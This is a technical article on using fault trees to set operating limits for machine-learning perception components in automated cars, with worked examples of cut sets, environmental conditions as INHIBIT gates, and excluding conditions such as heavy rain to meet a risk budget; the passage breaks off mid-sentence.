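# Fault trees and the operating limits of machine-learning components

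## Fault trees, operating domains and learned components

A fault tree is a logic diagram of the ways a system can fail. The engineer writes one unwanted event at the top, such as a car failing to brake for a pedestrian, and works down through its causes until each remaining cause is simple enough to assign a probability to. The method is about sixty years old, and engineers in nuclear power, aviation and the chemical industry use it on pumps, relays and valves.

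Cars now also contain learned components, which are parts whose behaviour developers fitted to data by machine learning. One example is a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images. Even when the hardware is intact and the code runs as intended, it can miss a pedestrian because it is dusk, or raining, or the pedestrian is pushing furniture on a trolley. Someone therefore has to state the conditions in which the component may work, such as the type of road, speed, light and weather. These conditions are its operating domain, and an operating limit is a boundary of that domain that the system may not cross in use.

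Developers and regulators can use a fault tree as one way to choose operating limits. They decide how often the unwanted event may happen, trace it down to the errors of individual components, and then permit only the conditions in which those errors are rare enough. Most of the difficulty is in obtaining the numbers, since the arithmetic is easy.

H. A. Watson devised fault tree analysis at Bell Laboratories in the early 1960s, for a US Air Force study of the Minuteman missile's launch control system. Jahanian (2025), in *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*, dates the method to 1961. The standard text is NUREG-0492, the *Fault Tree Handbook* by Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981), which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in January 1981. It grew out of a course for the Commission's staff and contractors. In its *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002),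 NASA still ranked NUREG-0492 as the leading technical source on how to carry out the analysis. An international standard, IEC 61025, describes the method for industry in general.

### A tree for a missed pedestrian

Take a car with two learned components, one network that looks for pedestrians in camera images and another that looks for them in the point clouds of a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The car brakes if either network reports a pedestrian. A brake controller, an ordinary piece of electronics, carries out the command. The tree for this car has three levels:

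```
T: the car fails to brake for a pedestrian in its path
└─ OR
   ├─ B: the brake controller fails
   └─ AND
      ├─ C: the camera network misses the pedestrian
      └─ L: the lidar network misses the pedestrian
```

T is the top event, the unwanted event whose causes the tree shows. B, C and L are basic events, causes that the analyst does not break down further. Gates connect the basic events to the top event. The output of an OR gate occurs if at least one of its inputs occurs, and the output of an AND gate occurs only if all of them do. The *Fault Tree Handbook* explains that an input to an OR gate restates the output with its cause specified. For example, "the car fails to brake because the controller failed" is one way of failing to brake. The inputs to an AND gate, however, are different events that together cause the output.

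This tree has an AND gate because the developers designed the car to brake on a report from either network. If they had required both networks to agree, a single miss would prevent braking, and the gate would be an OR. They might have chosen that design to reduce needless braking, which is more frequent when either report is enough. But needless braking is a different top event and needs its own tree. A fault tree covers only the faults that lead to its top event, and among those only the ones the analyst found credible.

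The useful thing to extract from a tree is its list of minimal cut sets. A cut set, in the definition that Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026), in *Actual causality in fault trees*, use, is a set of basic events that brings about the top event, and it is minimal if no smaller set inside it would do the same. Three basic events can combine in eight ways, from none of them to all three, so for this tree one can simply check. Five of the eight combinations produce T:

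- B alone
- C and L
- B and C
- B and L
- B, C and L

The last three are not minimal because they all contain B, which is enough by itself. That leaves two minimal cut sets, {B} and {C, L}. The car fails to brake exactly when the controller fails or both networks miss the pedestrian.

Checking every combination becomes hopeless as trees grow, because each further basic event doubles the number. Engineers use Boolean algebra instead, writing a plus sign for OR and a dot for AND. The car's tree is then T = B + C·L, which is already a list of minimal cut sets. Larger trees need some work. Vesely and colleagues take a tree with the equation

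T = (A + B + C) · (C + A·B)

in which the letters stand for three unspecified failures (so B here has nothing to do with the brake controller). Multiplying out gives six terms: A·C, A·A·B, B·C, B·A·B, C·C and C·A·B. Two rules clear most of them away. An event combined with itself is just the event, so C·C becomes C and A·A·B becomes A·B. And any term that contains a shorter term adds nothing to it, so C absorbs A·C, B·C and C·A·B. What remains is T = C + A·B, the same shape as the car's tree. The authors attach it to a water supply in which C is a valve stuck shut and A and B are two pumps that fail to run. The reactor gets no water if the valve fails or if both pumps do.

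### Putting probabilities on the gates

So far the tree contains no numbers, and an engineer can learn a good deal from it without any. To calculate with it, one gives each basic event a probability and works upwards. Dang, Peterseim and colleagues (2025), in *Fuzzy Fault Trees*, state the two rules for inputs with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

AND gate: p = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ

OR gate: p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

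Under the second rule, the probability of an OR gate's output is one minus the product of the probabilities that each input does not occur, because the output fails to occur only if none of the inputs occurs. Both rules require independence, which means that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. Without independence, the AND gate needs the general formula that Jahanian gives alongside the simple one, P(C and L) = P(C) · P(L given C). For example, fog that blinds the camera may well make the lidar more likely to miss too.

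Suppose, with figures invented for the purpose, that each time a pedestrian steps out the controller fails with probability 0.00001, the camera network misses with probability 0.01 and the lidar network with probability 0.02. If the events are independent, the AND gate gives 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, and the OR gate gives

P(T) = 1 − (1 − 0.00001)(1 − 0.0002) ≈ 0.00021,

or about one failure to brake in 4,800 encounters. Adding the probabilities of the two minimal cut sets gives practically the same figure. When cut sets are improbable, engineers often just add them up, and since the sum can only be too high, the shortcut errs on the safe side.

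The double miss contributes about 95 per cent of the 0.00021 and the controller the rest, although a controller failure is enough on its own and the networks have to fail together. In hardware it tends to be the other way round. The *Fault Tree Handbook* works through the example of a pressure tank bursting, with component failure probabilities between five in a million and one in ten thousand. There a single relay accounts for 86 per cent of the risk, and pairs of failures for less than a tenth of one per cent. An engineer used to such trees looks first for single points of failure. When learned components miss one time in fifty or a hundred, two of them failing together can matter more than a single point of failure.

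Calculating gate by gate can give the wrong probability even when all the basic events are independent. Dang and colleagues point out that the rules are correct only if the inputs of a gate share no basic event further down. The unsimplified water supply tree breaks this condition because A, B and C each appear in both brackets. If each of the three failures has a probability of 0.1, the gate-by-gate calculation gives 0.271 for the first bracket, 0.109 for the second and about 0.030 for their product. The simplified tree, C + A·B, gives the correct answer of 0.109, more than three times as much. This is a practical reason to find the minimal cut sets before calculating probabilities, though the exact calculation is hard for large trees with many shared events, and analysts leave it to software.

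A low calculated probability of failure also depends on which events the analyst left out. Vesely and colleagues imagine an analyst who considers only events with probabilities of about one in a thousand or more, then duplicates the parts involved, which lowers the calculated probability of system failure to one in a million. Events with a probability of one in ten thousand, omitted as too rare, now account for most of the risk, and the system is a hundred times more likely to fail than calculated. The car's fault tree could lead to the same mistake because it omits two events: the planning program failing to act on a correct detection, and the failure of a power supply shared by both sensors.

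### Operating domains and what an approval covers

The usual definition of the operating domain for road vehicles comes from SAE International's *J3016* (2021), which also defines the levels of driving automation. *J3016* calls it the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the conditions under which a "given driving automation system or feature thereof" is meant to function. These can include weather, place, time of day, and the traffic or road features that must be present or absent. One of its examples is a driverless vehicle designed to operate only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has since published its own standard, *Road Vehicles*, which provides a taxonomy and a format for describing such domains.

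The boundary of an operating domain is less precise than its definition suggests. SAE International describes a motorway feature that requires clearly visible lane lines. When the lines are faded for a short stretch, the feature continues for a while using its map and the vehicle ahead. It hands control back to the human only if the lines stay hidden for longer.

Fault tree analysts had a similar idea long before automated cars. The *Fault Tree Handbook* classifies a component's faults by whether they occur in conditions the component was qualified for. If a tank bursts below the maximum pressure it was built for, because of a bad weld, the fault is primary. If it bursts above that pressure, the fault is secondary, because someone exposed the tank to conditions it was not qualified for. Similarly, if an automated car's system misses a pedestrian within its operating limits, the failure is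 attributed to the system, but outside those limits it is attributed to whoever let the system run there.

Here, a system is licensed for a domain if an authority has approved it for use only under declared conditions, which gives the domain's boundary legal force. Either the authority or the manufacturer can declare those conditions. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, specifies much of the domain in the rule itself. Its first version, in force from January 2021, limited the system to 60 kilometres per hour and to roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. A 2022 amendment raised the speed limit to 130 kilometres per hour. In California, under rules that the Department of Motor Vehicles introduced in 2018, a manufacturer that wants to deploy driverless cars describes the operational design domain in its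 application, names the conditions that the cars cannot handle, such as fog or snow, and certifies that they will not drive themselves outside the domain.

In both schemes, approval applies to the vehicle or its driving system, not to a component such as the camera network. The SAE definition likewise covers the operating domain of a system or feature, but not of the parts inside it. Yet the weaknesses that make a limit necessary are often in a part. If the camera network performs poorly at dusk, the developer has to work out how this affects the car, which also has a lidar and may drive slowly enough for the weakness not to matter. A fault tree suits this step because it links basic events in the components to a top event in the system.

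### Why a learned component is an awkward basic event

For hardware, the probability of a basic event usually comes from a failure rate. Jahanian works through a safety system with a sensor that fails at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour and whose faults stay hidden until a technician tests it, every four years. Four years is 35,040 hours, so the probability that the sensor fails before the next test is about 0.00175. On average, a sensor that fails has been faulty for half the interval by the time it is tested, so the probability that it is faulty at a random moment is about 0.00088. An engineer can reduce this probability by buying a better sensor, or halve it by testing every two years.

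None of these measures works on a pedestrian detector. Its weights, the numbers set during training, do not wear out. After four years the network is the same, and it will usually give the same answer to the same image as it did on the first day. There is also nothing to repair. The hardware around it does age, and an analyst can treat a dead camera in the old way, but the miss at dusk happens with a working camera. The field's terms do not fit such events well. SAE International defines a system failure as a malfunction, and for systems that only support a human driver it explicitly excludes momentary lapses caused by the limits of the design.

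The input varies from one encounter to the next. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists several ways in which the input determines whether a vision system errs. Distant objects are ambiguous, more so in low light, rain, fog or dust. Training data have gaps, and networks make more mistakes in situations that are rare in the data. Networks also learn accidental regularities. One system meant to tell bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. This last kind of error is the most troublesome for anyone who writes operating limits, because a developer will think to check how darkness affects a detector but may never think to check how the background does.

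Testing cannot close the gap completely. The National Academies point out that data specify what a learned component should do, and that no one can collect data for every combination of camera image and lidar point cloud. Novel objects appear inside the operating domain as well as outside it. The check that the car is still within its domain may also depend on a neural network that estimates light and fog from camera images, and that network makes errors too.

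An analyst can still write a fixed probability beside the event C, such as the 0.01 in the example above, but a network's probability of missing a pedestrian depends on which encounters are counted. In a well-known example from medical imaging, a system trained on patients at a university hospital often does worse at a hospital that treats mainly veterans or rural patients, even though the software is the same. Similarly, a car's camera network might miss one pedestrian in a thousand by day and one in twenty at night. If a tenth of its encounters happen at night, it misses about 0.6 per cent of all pedestrians; if half of them do, it misses about 2.6 per cent. The tree has room for only one number beside C and doesn't record the mix of day and night encounters that the number assumes.

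## Environmental conditions as events in a fault tree

An analyst can show the mix of day and night encounters behind the camera network's miss rate by making darkness a separate event in the tree. To do that, the analyst needs a way to describe a component that gives a wrong output although nothing in it has broken. The car industry has one in ISO 21448, a 2022 standard on the "safety of the intended functionality".

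ISO 21448 covers hazards from functional insufficiencies, which are weaknesses in a system that works as built, while the older ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, explain that insufficiencies can be gaps in the requirements or limits of the technology. For a pedestrian detector, omitting wheelchairs from the specification is a gap in the requirements, and a network's poor detection in low light is a limit of the technology. These insufficiencies cause harm only when the car meets circumstances that expose them. ISO 21448's term for such circumstances is "triggering condition", and *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) gives unusual road users, weather, glare and electromagnetic interference as examples.

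A wrong output requires both a weakness in the component and a condition that exposes it. The camera network's weakness in low light is still present at noon but has no effect, and dusk does not cause errors in a detector that works well in the dark.

### The INHIBIT gate

Fault trees have long had a symbol, the INHIBIT gate, for an input that causes an output only if a stated condition holds. NASA defines it as a special case of the AND gate with a single input. In one of NASA's examples, the input is a set of chemical reagents and the condition is the presence of a catalyst. In another, a rubber sealing ring fails only if the temperature is too low for the rubber to stay pliable.

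With two such gates, the analyst can split the camera network's misses by time of day:

```
C: the camera network misses the pedestrian
└─ OR
   ├─ INHIBIT, on condition N: it is night
   │  └─ Cn: the network misses a pedestrian it meets at night
   └─ INHIBIT, on condition D: it is day
      └─ Cd: the network misses a pedestrian it meets by day
```

An AND gate multiplies the probability of the condition by the probability of a miss given that condition. In the earlier example, a tenth of encounters happen at night, and the network misses one in twenty at night and one in a thousand by day. The night branch gives 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 and the day branch 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009. No encounter happens both by day and at night, so the two add up to 0.0059, or about 0.6 per cent, as before. But the tree now separates facts about the network from facts about its surroundings. If the operator moves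 the car to a city where half the encounters happen at night, the analyst changes N and D and leaves Cn and Cd alone.

Putting this into the car's tree gives

T = B + N·Cn·L + D·Cd·L

Suppose the lidar network misses one pedestrian in fifty both by day and at night, since a lidar supplies its own light, and its misses are independent of the camera's. Night encounters then contribute 0.005 × 0.02 = 0.0001 to the probability that both miss a pedestrian, and day encounters contribute 0.000018. Night encounters therefore account for about 85 per cent of the double misses, although they are only a tenth of all encounters.

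The INHIBIT gate differs from a plain AND gate in meaning. An AND gate usually joins two failures, and an engineer who finds two failures in a minimal cut set is somewhat reassured because both have to happen. An INHIBIT gate joins a failure to a condition such as night, which comes every evening and which maintenance cannot make rarer. NASA notes that analysts usually sort cut sets by the number of events in them, so {N, Cn, L} ranks as a triple although only two of its events are errors. A developer can make a failure rarer by buying or training a better part, but deals with a condition by keeping the car out of it.

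### Trees for faults and weaknesses together

In 2022, Marc Zeller of Siemens proposed the Component Fault and Deficiency Tree, which covers both kinds of cause. It builds on the component fault tree, introduced in 2003, which gives each component a small tree with marked points where errors arrive from other components and where they leave. The camera network's tree might take in "blurred image" from the camera and pass on "pedestrian missed" to the program that combines the sensors. Connecting the small trees in the same way as the components produces the tree for the whole system. Zeller adds another kind of leaf, the deficiency, to the ordinary basic events. *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, a set of slides by Zeller from 2023, defines a deficiency as a weakness combined with its triggering condition.

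*PANORover* (Zeller, Kupriyanov and Beck, 2021) describes the case study, a toy vehicle that a person drives by remote control. When the vehicle detects an obstacle, it overrides the driver and automatically brakes or slows down. It has short-range distance sensors (infrared in the 2021 description, ultrasonic in the slides) and a camera whose images go to a neural network. The engineers drew a tree for every component, from the motors back to the sensors, and looked for the minimal cut sets of two hazards, a collision and an unintended stop. Cut sets with no protective measure against them showed where the design needed work. Zeller judges the method feasible and likes that different experts can build the pieces separately. However, the slides don't include a count of hazards found or missed, and a toy vehicle is an easy test.

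The new leaf makes the tree shorter without changing its logic; Zeller and colleagues had already put functional insufficiencies into plain component fault trees in 2021. But it also makes operating limits harder to derive, because a leaf such as "misses pedestrians in the dark" does not represent darkness as a separate event. If the lidar network also had a leaf involving darkness, the two would look unrelated, and nobody could tell from the tree what would happen if the car were not driven at night. Zeller concedes that separate leaves for weakness and condition are sometimes better, and adds that no method yet exists for assigning a probability to a deficiency.

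In 2020, as part of the German research project PEGASUS, Kramer, Neurohr and colleagues adapted the car industry's existing hazard analysis tools into one method that identifies and quantifies hazardous scenarios. The method covers both malfunctions and functional insufficiencies. They developed it with German manufacturers and suppliers and applied it to the Highway-Chauffeur, a conceptual automated driving function that the project used as a common reference.

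Such a tree is often called a cause tree in work under ISO 21448. The engineer still works down from a hazard, but the leaves are weaknesses and the situations that trigger them. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, draw one for a feature that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel on motorways. The car is on a similar road beside a motorway, but the perception software places it on the motorway, so the car offers the feature. The driver accepts, and the car computes a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits something. Under ISO 26262 this hazard requires no special safety measures, because the driver is responsible for using the feature only where it is allowed. Under ISO 21448 it requires a further assessment of the remaining risk, and the cause tree leads down to a flaw in what the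 software learned. Abbaspour and colleagues then want each leaf matched to a class of driving scenarios with its own test target, so that the tests together show whether the risk stays below a limit such as one unwanted event per million kilometres.

In this example, the triggering condition lies outside the operating domain, and the software that should have kept the car inside the domain failed. A fault tree meant to justify an operating limit therefore also needs an event for misreading that limit.

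### A valet parking study, from hazard to numerical limits

In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) also assign numbers to the conditions. Their system parks a driverless car. A neural network detects obstacles, and the car brakes if one is too close. The safety requirement is that a moving car must not hit a pedestrian.

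The analysis begins with the hazard, a failure to detect an object properly, and the chain of events around it. When an object is present, the network must detect it and the car must brake, or there is a collision. A recursive procedure turns this chain into a fault tree with AND and OR gates. The analyst lists an event's causes, chooses the gate, and repeats the process for each cause until an event has no further causes, then attaches the relevant operating conditions to that event. For detection, these are rain, fog, snow, light, the angle of the sun, speed and the curvature of the road. For braking, they are speed and the road surface, which may be wet, snow-covered or gravel.

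In this tree, the conditions are labels on the leaves and have no gate of their own. Speed appears beside detection, braking and collision, but the tree does not represent it as a single event that affects all three.

Next, each condition gets numerical classes, which the study aligns with an industry guide:

| Condition | Measured as | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | cm per hour | light below 0.25, moderate up to 0.77, heavy from there |
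| Fog | visibility in metres | five classes, divided at 1,610, 805, 244 and 60 |
| Snow | visibility in kilometres | light from 1, moderate from 0.5, heavy below that |
| Light around the car | lux | five classes, from "sunlight" (about 108 and above) to "overcast night" (below 0.0001) |
| The car's own lights | lux | low below 50, high from 50 to 150 |
| Speed | km/h | low below 31, medium up to 60, high above that |

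These classes describe the weather, not what the car can handle. To determine the car's limits, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance fit a decision tree, which is unrelated to a fault tree, to records of simulated drives. The algorithm finds the variable and threshold that best separate the good drives from the bad, splits the records there, and repeats the search within each part. The resulting rules place a combination of conditions inside or outside the operating domain.

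Two of the printed rules contradict each other. One excludes every speed above 43.79, and the other allows speeds above 56.64 if the rain figure is at most 1.84. Their other conditions are the same, so a car doing 60 in little rain is both outside and inside its domain. A single decision tree cannot produce both rules, because each split sends a case down only one branch. The first rule was probably meant to exclude only speeds between 43.79 and 56.64. That would remove the contradiction, but the result is stranger, because the car may drive at 60 but not at 50, and both speeds are too high for a car park.

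Other rules look just as odd. They give no units, but if they use the table's units, 1.84 is more than twice the threshold for heavy rain. For high speed and still heavier rain, the rules allow visibility of up to 2,615 metres but nothing clearer.

A likely explanation is too little data. If the few fast drives in the simulation happened to go well, the algorithm will permit fast driving, because it does not account for braking distance. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance do not report how many drives they used. A boundary fitted this way is least reliable where examples are few, as is the detector it is supposed to protect. Engineers can catch much of this by checking that every combination of conditions falls under exactly one rule, and that making a condition worse never turns a refusal into permission. They can also enforce the second requirement during fitting.

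Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance finally convert the fault tree into a Bayesian network, a graph of linked probabilities that computes a confidence score from the current weather and speed while the car drives. Experts supply the initial probabilities. The study lists no minimal cut sets and computes no probability for the top event. Its fault tree helped identify the relevant conditions, but the thresholds came from an industry guide and a simulator, and none was derived from a tolerable probability of hitting a pedestrian.

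### Fog by degrees, and conditions that only sometimes matter

A fault-tree gate accepts only true or false, but fog density varies continuously. In the valet parking classes, visibilities of 245 metres and 243 metres fall on different sides of a boundary, although the difference is too small to affect any detector. Performance can also vary a lot within one class. For example, a network might miss 3 per cent of pedestrians when visibility is near 240 metres and 30 per cent when it is near 60. If nine in ten encounters in the class are at the clearer end and the rest are at the foggier end, the miss rate for the class is 5.7 per cent. If the encounters are split evenly, it is 16.5 per cent. The miss rate for a single class of fog therefore depends on the mix of visibilities within it, just as a combined rate for day and night depends on the mix of the two.

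Narrower classes reduce the problem but increase the number of combinations. The six conditions in the table already combine in 1,350 ways, and even without the impossible combinations, no developer will have enough test drives for each.

*SOTIF-Analysis Using Fuzzy Cause Trees* (Herd, Kreutz and Trapp, 2025) uses fuzzy logic instead. A statement such as "the fog is dense" can then be true to a degree of, say, 0.7, and that degree changes gradually rather than jumping at a class boundary. But the degree measures how well the word "dense" fits, not how often dense fog occurs, so a developer who has to show that collisions are rarer than some limit still has to convert degrees into probabilities. An operating limit also still needs a threshold, because the car has to stop driving itself at some level of visibility.

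The other hard case is a condition that does not always have its effect. In the example above, the network still detects nineteen out of twenty pedestrians at night, so darkness and a weakness in low light are not enough to cause a miss. Cn stands for everything else a miss requires. For this situation, the analyst can use a variant of the INHIBIT gate and write beside it the fraction of occasions on which the cause leads to the output.

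The one miss in twenty may be due to a dark coat, a broken street lamp, or a van that hides the pedestrian's legs. The analyst can make each of these a separate condition in the tree, and the more conditions the tree contains, the closer the remaining fractions should come to zero or one. With a learned component the list never ends, as the bear detector that relied on snow shows. The fraction covers all the unlisted conditions, and it changes when their mix changes, for example in winter, when more people wear dark coats.

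It also depends on what counts as a miss. Burton (2022) points out in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that a requirement to detect pedestrians is too vague unless it states the distance, how much of the person may be hidden, and how many consecutive wrong outputs the system can tolerate. The network processes many camera images a second, and missing a pedestrian in one of them is usually harmless. Cn therefore has to mean that the network misses the pedestrian for so long that the car can no longer stop in time, which depends on the car's speed.

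### Whether a design weakness can have a probability

Safety engineers traditionally separate random failures from systematic ones. A relay wears out unpredictably, so it has a failure rate. A design error is present in every copy from the start and shows up whenever the same circumstances recur, so engineers try to prevent it through careful development and do not give it a rate. A network's weakness in low light looks like a design error, because the network will miss the same pedestrian every time it is given the same image. On this view, the 0.05 beside Cn is a mistake. In slides on quantitative fault tree analysis, Carlson accepts single failure probabilities for hardware but not for software or machine learning, and proposes histograms that record more about how a component fails.

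The reply is that the inputs arrive at random even if the network is perfectly predictable. Burton puts this in a formula. Give every possible input i the probability P(i) with which it occurs in the operating domain. Then, rearranged to show failures,

P(failure) = (sum of P(i) over the inputs in the domain on which the network fails) / (sum of P(i) over all inputs in the domain)

Even if the network fails on a fixed set of inputs, encountering one of them is a matter of chance, and the fault tree should include that probability. ISO 21448 works on the same basis and requires quantitative acceptance criteria. According to *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024), a supplier who develops a component separately from the car can work from an allowed rate for the component's insufficiencies, derived from assumptions about how the carmaker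 will use it.

This answers the claim that no such probability exists, although the number still depends on the mix of encounters. Burton says that nobody can know P(i) perfectly for something as complex as driving, so any measured rate is an approximation. Errors can also cluster in ways that an average doesn't show. Relay failures are scattered across a fleet of cars, but a network that misses one pedestrian in twenty at night might miss every pedestrian at one badly lit crossing, every evening, in every car of that model. A requirement may therefore have to limit how errors are distributed as well as how many there are. Burton's examples are a maximum number of errors in a row and equal error rates across classes of input.

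### Accidents in which no component fails

Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, has long argued that accidents can happen even when every component works as specified. The cause then lies in how the components interact or in the specifications themselves, and a fault tree that includes only component failures will not contain it.

Suppose, for example, that the pedestrian car's planning program avoids needless braking by braking only after ten detections of the same person in a row, and that the tracking program starts a new count whenever someone disappears behind an object. Both programs follow their specifications. The count for a child walking behind a row of bollards never reaches ten, so the car does not brake. The top event has happened without B, C or L, because both networks detected the child and the brake controller was ready.

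The mathematics does not require the leaves to be failures, however. NASA's list of symbols includes the house event, which is normally expected to occur, and an INHIBIT gate takes any condition the analyst writes beside it. Once someone has noticed the problem with the count, "pedestrian walks behind a row of objects" can go into the tree with the counting rule as the weakness. This weakness also fits ISO 21448, whose functional insufficiencies include gaps in the specification. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) adds that these insufficiencies can exist at the vehicle level as well as in the vehicle's parts.

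Leveson's objection is stronger as a point about discovery. An analyst who asks how each component could fail is unlikely to think of the bollards. Leveson's own method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), considers unsafe control actions instead. As Abbaspour and colleagues describe it, the analyst looks for these by modelling the controllers, sensors, actuators and people involved, together with their surroundings. "The brake command comes too late" is one such action, and asking how it could happen leads fairly directly to the counting rule. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), a German paper, applies STPA to the search for triggering conditions.

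The two methods work together reasonably well, and Abbaspour and colleagues recommend both for AI models. Some STPA findings will lose detail when the analyst adds them to a tree. The bollard accident, for example, depends on a sequence of events, which an ordinary AND or OR gate cannot express, so the analyst has to represent the whole sequence as a single event. But STPA does not assign probabilities, so a developer who has to keep collisions below a stated rate will need a tree, or a similar method, to calculate the expected rate.

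## From minimal cut sets to operating limits

A fault tree usually takes conditions as given and yields a probability. To set an operating limit, the developer works in the other direction. The starting point is the risk budget, which is the highest probability of the top event that the developer or a regulator will accept. The search is then for conditions in which the car stays within that budget. The procedure has four steps:

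1. Set a risk budget for the top event.
2. List the minimal cut sets and calculate their probabilities.
3. Mark the cut sets that contain an environmental condition, such as night or heavy rain.
4. Exclude conditions from the operating domain until the probabilities of the remaining cut sets add up to no more than the budget.

For example, if the car never drives itself in heavy rain, a cut set that includes heavy rain cannot occur, however badly the networks perform in rain.

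### Heavy rain and the double miss

This example returns to the car with the camera and lidar networks, using new invented figures. The top event is that both networks miss a pedestrian. Heavy rain (R) occurs in 5 per cent of encounters. Each network makes ordinary misses in any weather, with probability 0.001 for the camera (C₀) and 0.002 for the lidar (L₀). In heavy rain, each also makes extra misses, with probability 0.04 for the camera (Cᵣ) and 0.10 for the lidar (Lᵣ). A real developer would have to estimate all of these probabilities from tests.

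```
T: both networks miss the pedestrian
└─ AND
   ├─ C: the camera network misses the pedestrian
   │  └─ OR
   │     ├─ C₀: ordinary miss
   │     └─ INHIBIT, on condition R: heavy rain
   │        └─ Cᵣ: extra miss in rain
   └─ L: the lidar network misses the pedestrian
      └─ OR
         ├─ L₀: ordinary miss
         └─ INHIBIT, on condition R: heavy rain
            └─ Lᵣ: extra miss in rain
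```

One standard way to list the cut sets, which Jahanian sets out, starts with the top event in a table and replaces each gate by its inputs. The inputs of an AND gate go into the same row, and those of an OR gate go into separate rows. Here the first row is "C, L". Replacing C gives two rows, "C₀, L" and "R, Cᵣ, L", and replacing L in each of them gives four:

| Minimal cut set | Calculation | Probability per encounter |
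|---|---|---|
| {C₀, L₀} | 0.001 × 0.002 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| {R, Cᵣ, L₀} | 0.05 × 0.04 × 0.002 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| {R, C₀, Lᵣ} | 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.10 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| {R, Cᵣ, Lᵣ} | 0.05 × 0.04 × 0.10 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |

They sum to 211 double misses per million encounters. The exact figure is about 210, because the sum counts an encounter twice when two cut sets occur in it.

Suppose the budget is 10 per million, or 1 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter. The full domain exceeds it 21 times over. Three of the four cut sets contain R, so excluding heavy rain removes them all and leaves {C₀, L₀}, at 2 per million. The dry domain passes with room to spare, provided that the two networks' ordinary misses really are independent in dry weather. ("Dry" here means anything short of heavy rain.)

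Dealing only with the worst cut set, perhaps by adding a sensor that works whenever rain causes both networks to fail, would not quite be enough. The other three cut sets add up to 11 per million, which is still over the budget.

A limit also has to refer to something measurable. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, a 2024 paper, treats an operating domain as a collection of statements about attributes of the surroundings. "No heavy rain" would have to become a statement such as "rainfall below 0.77 centimetres per hour", the class boundary used in the valet parking study. The miss probabilities then have to come from tests that use the same boundary.

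### Counting the rain once

When the analyst expands the tree, the last row of the table first comes out as R, Cᵣ, R, Lᵣ, because each branch contains R. An event combined with itself is just that event, so the row reduces to R, Cᵣ, Lᵣ. Physically, the same rain falls on both sensors, so if it is raining on the camera, the probability that it is also raining on the lidar is one.

An analyst who forgets the rule multiplies by 0.05 twice and gets 0.05 × 0.04 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 1 × 10⁻⁵, a twentieth of the correct 2 × 10⁻⁴. Working up the tree gate by gate leads to the same mistake. The camera branch then has a probability of about 0.003 and the lidar branch about 0.007, and their product is 21 per million instead of the correct 210. With a budget of 10 per million, the full domain fails either way. But with a budget of 50, the wrong calculation would admit heavy rain, although the true probability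 is about four times the budget.

Counting a condition twice in the shared cut set underestimates the cut set's probability by a factor of one divided by the condition's probability. The error is therefore largest for rare conditions such as severe weather, which operating limits are supposed to deal with. If heavy rain accompanied one encounter in a thousand, the cut set would look a thousand times less probable than it is.

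The mistake is easy to make when different teams supply the component trees. The camera team may write "heavy rain" and the lidar team "precipitation above 8 mm/h", and the software will treat these as two unrelated events, as it would with Zeller's deficiency leaves. It is safer to define each condition once for the whole tree and have every team use that definition.

Another safeguard is to take the shared event out of the calculation altogether:

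T = C₀·L₀ + R·(C₀·Lᵣ + Cᵣ·L₀ + Cᵣ·Lᵣ)

The analyst can then treat wet and dry encounters separately and weight the results. In heavy rain, counting both ordinary and extra misses, the camera network misses the pedestrian in about 4.1 per cent of encounters and the lidar network in about 10.2 per cent. Both miss in about 0.417 per cent of rainy encounters, or 4,170 per million. Weighting the dry and rainy rates gives 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 4,170 ≈ 210 per million, as before. A pedestrian who steps out in heavy rain is about two thousand times as likely to go unnoticed as one who steps out in the dry.

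### Choosing what to exclude

When a tree contains only one condition, the developer has no choice about which to exclude. Suppose a larger tree has three cut sets that are each over the budget. Along with various misses, the first contains rain and night, the second fog and night, and the third snow and night. The developer has to exclude at least one condition from each set.

Mathematicians call this a hitting-set problem. A hitting set for a family of sets shares at least one member with each of them. *The minimal hitting set generation problem* (2016) lists fault diagnosis, data mining and computational biology among the fields where the problem arises. In fault tree analysis, the equivalent is the minimal path set, a smallest set of basic events whose absence guarantees that the top event does not occur. It must include at least one event from every minimal cut set. An example in *BFL*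 (2022), a paper on a logic for fault trees, has two cut sets of two events each, so there are four ways to pick one event from each. The choice is narrower for an operating limit, because a rule can prevent some events, such as a car driving in the rain, but not others, such as a network missing a pedestrian.

In the example, {night} and {rain, fog, snow} are both hitting sets. The number of rules is a poor measure of how much service the operator loses. Excluding night takes one rule, and excluding rain, fog and snow takes three. But if night makes up 30 per cent of driving time, rain 5 per cent, snow 2 per cent and fog 1 per cent, excluding night removes 30 per cent of the service, while excluding the other three conditions removes at most 8 per cent.

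The operator could give up even less by excluding only the dangerous combinations, such as rain at night. If bad weather is as common by night as by day, the operator gives up at most 2.4 per cent. However, the rule is more complicated. The car must detect both conditions, and it may have to stop at dusk in drizzle that was acceptable all afternoon.

A budget makes the problem slightly different from the textbook one, since harmless cut sets can stay. Written out, the task is to choose a set H of excluded conditions that

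minimises the cost of H,

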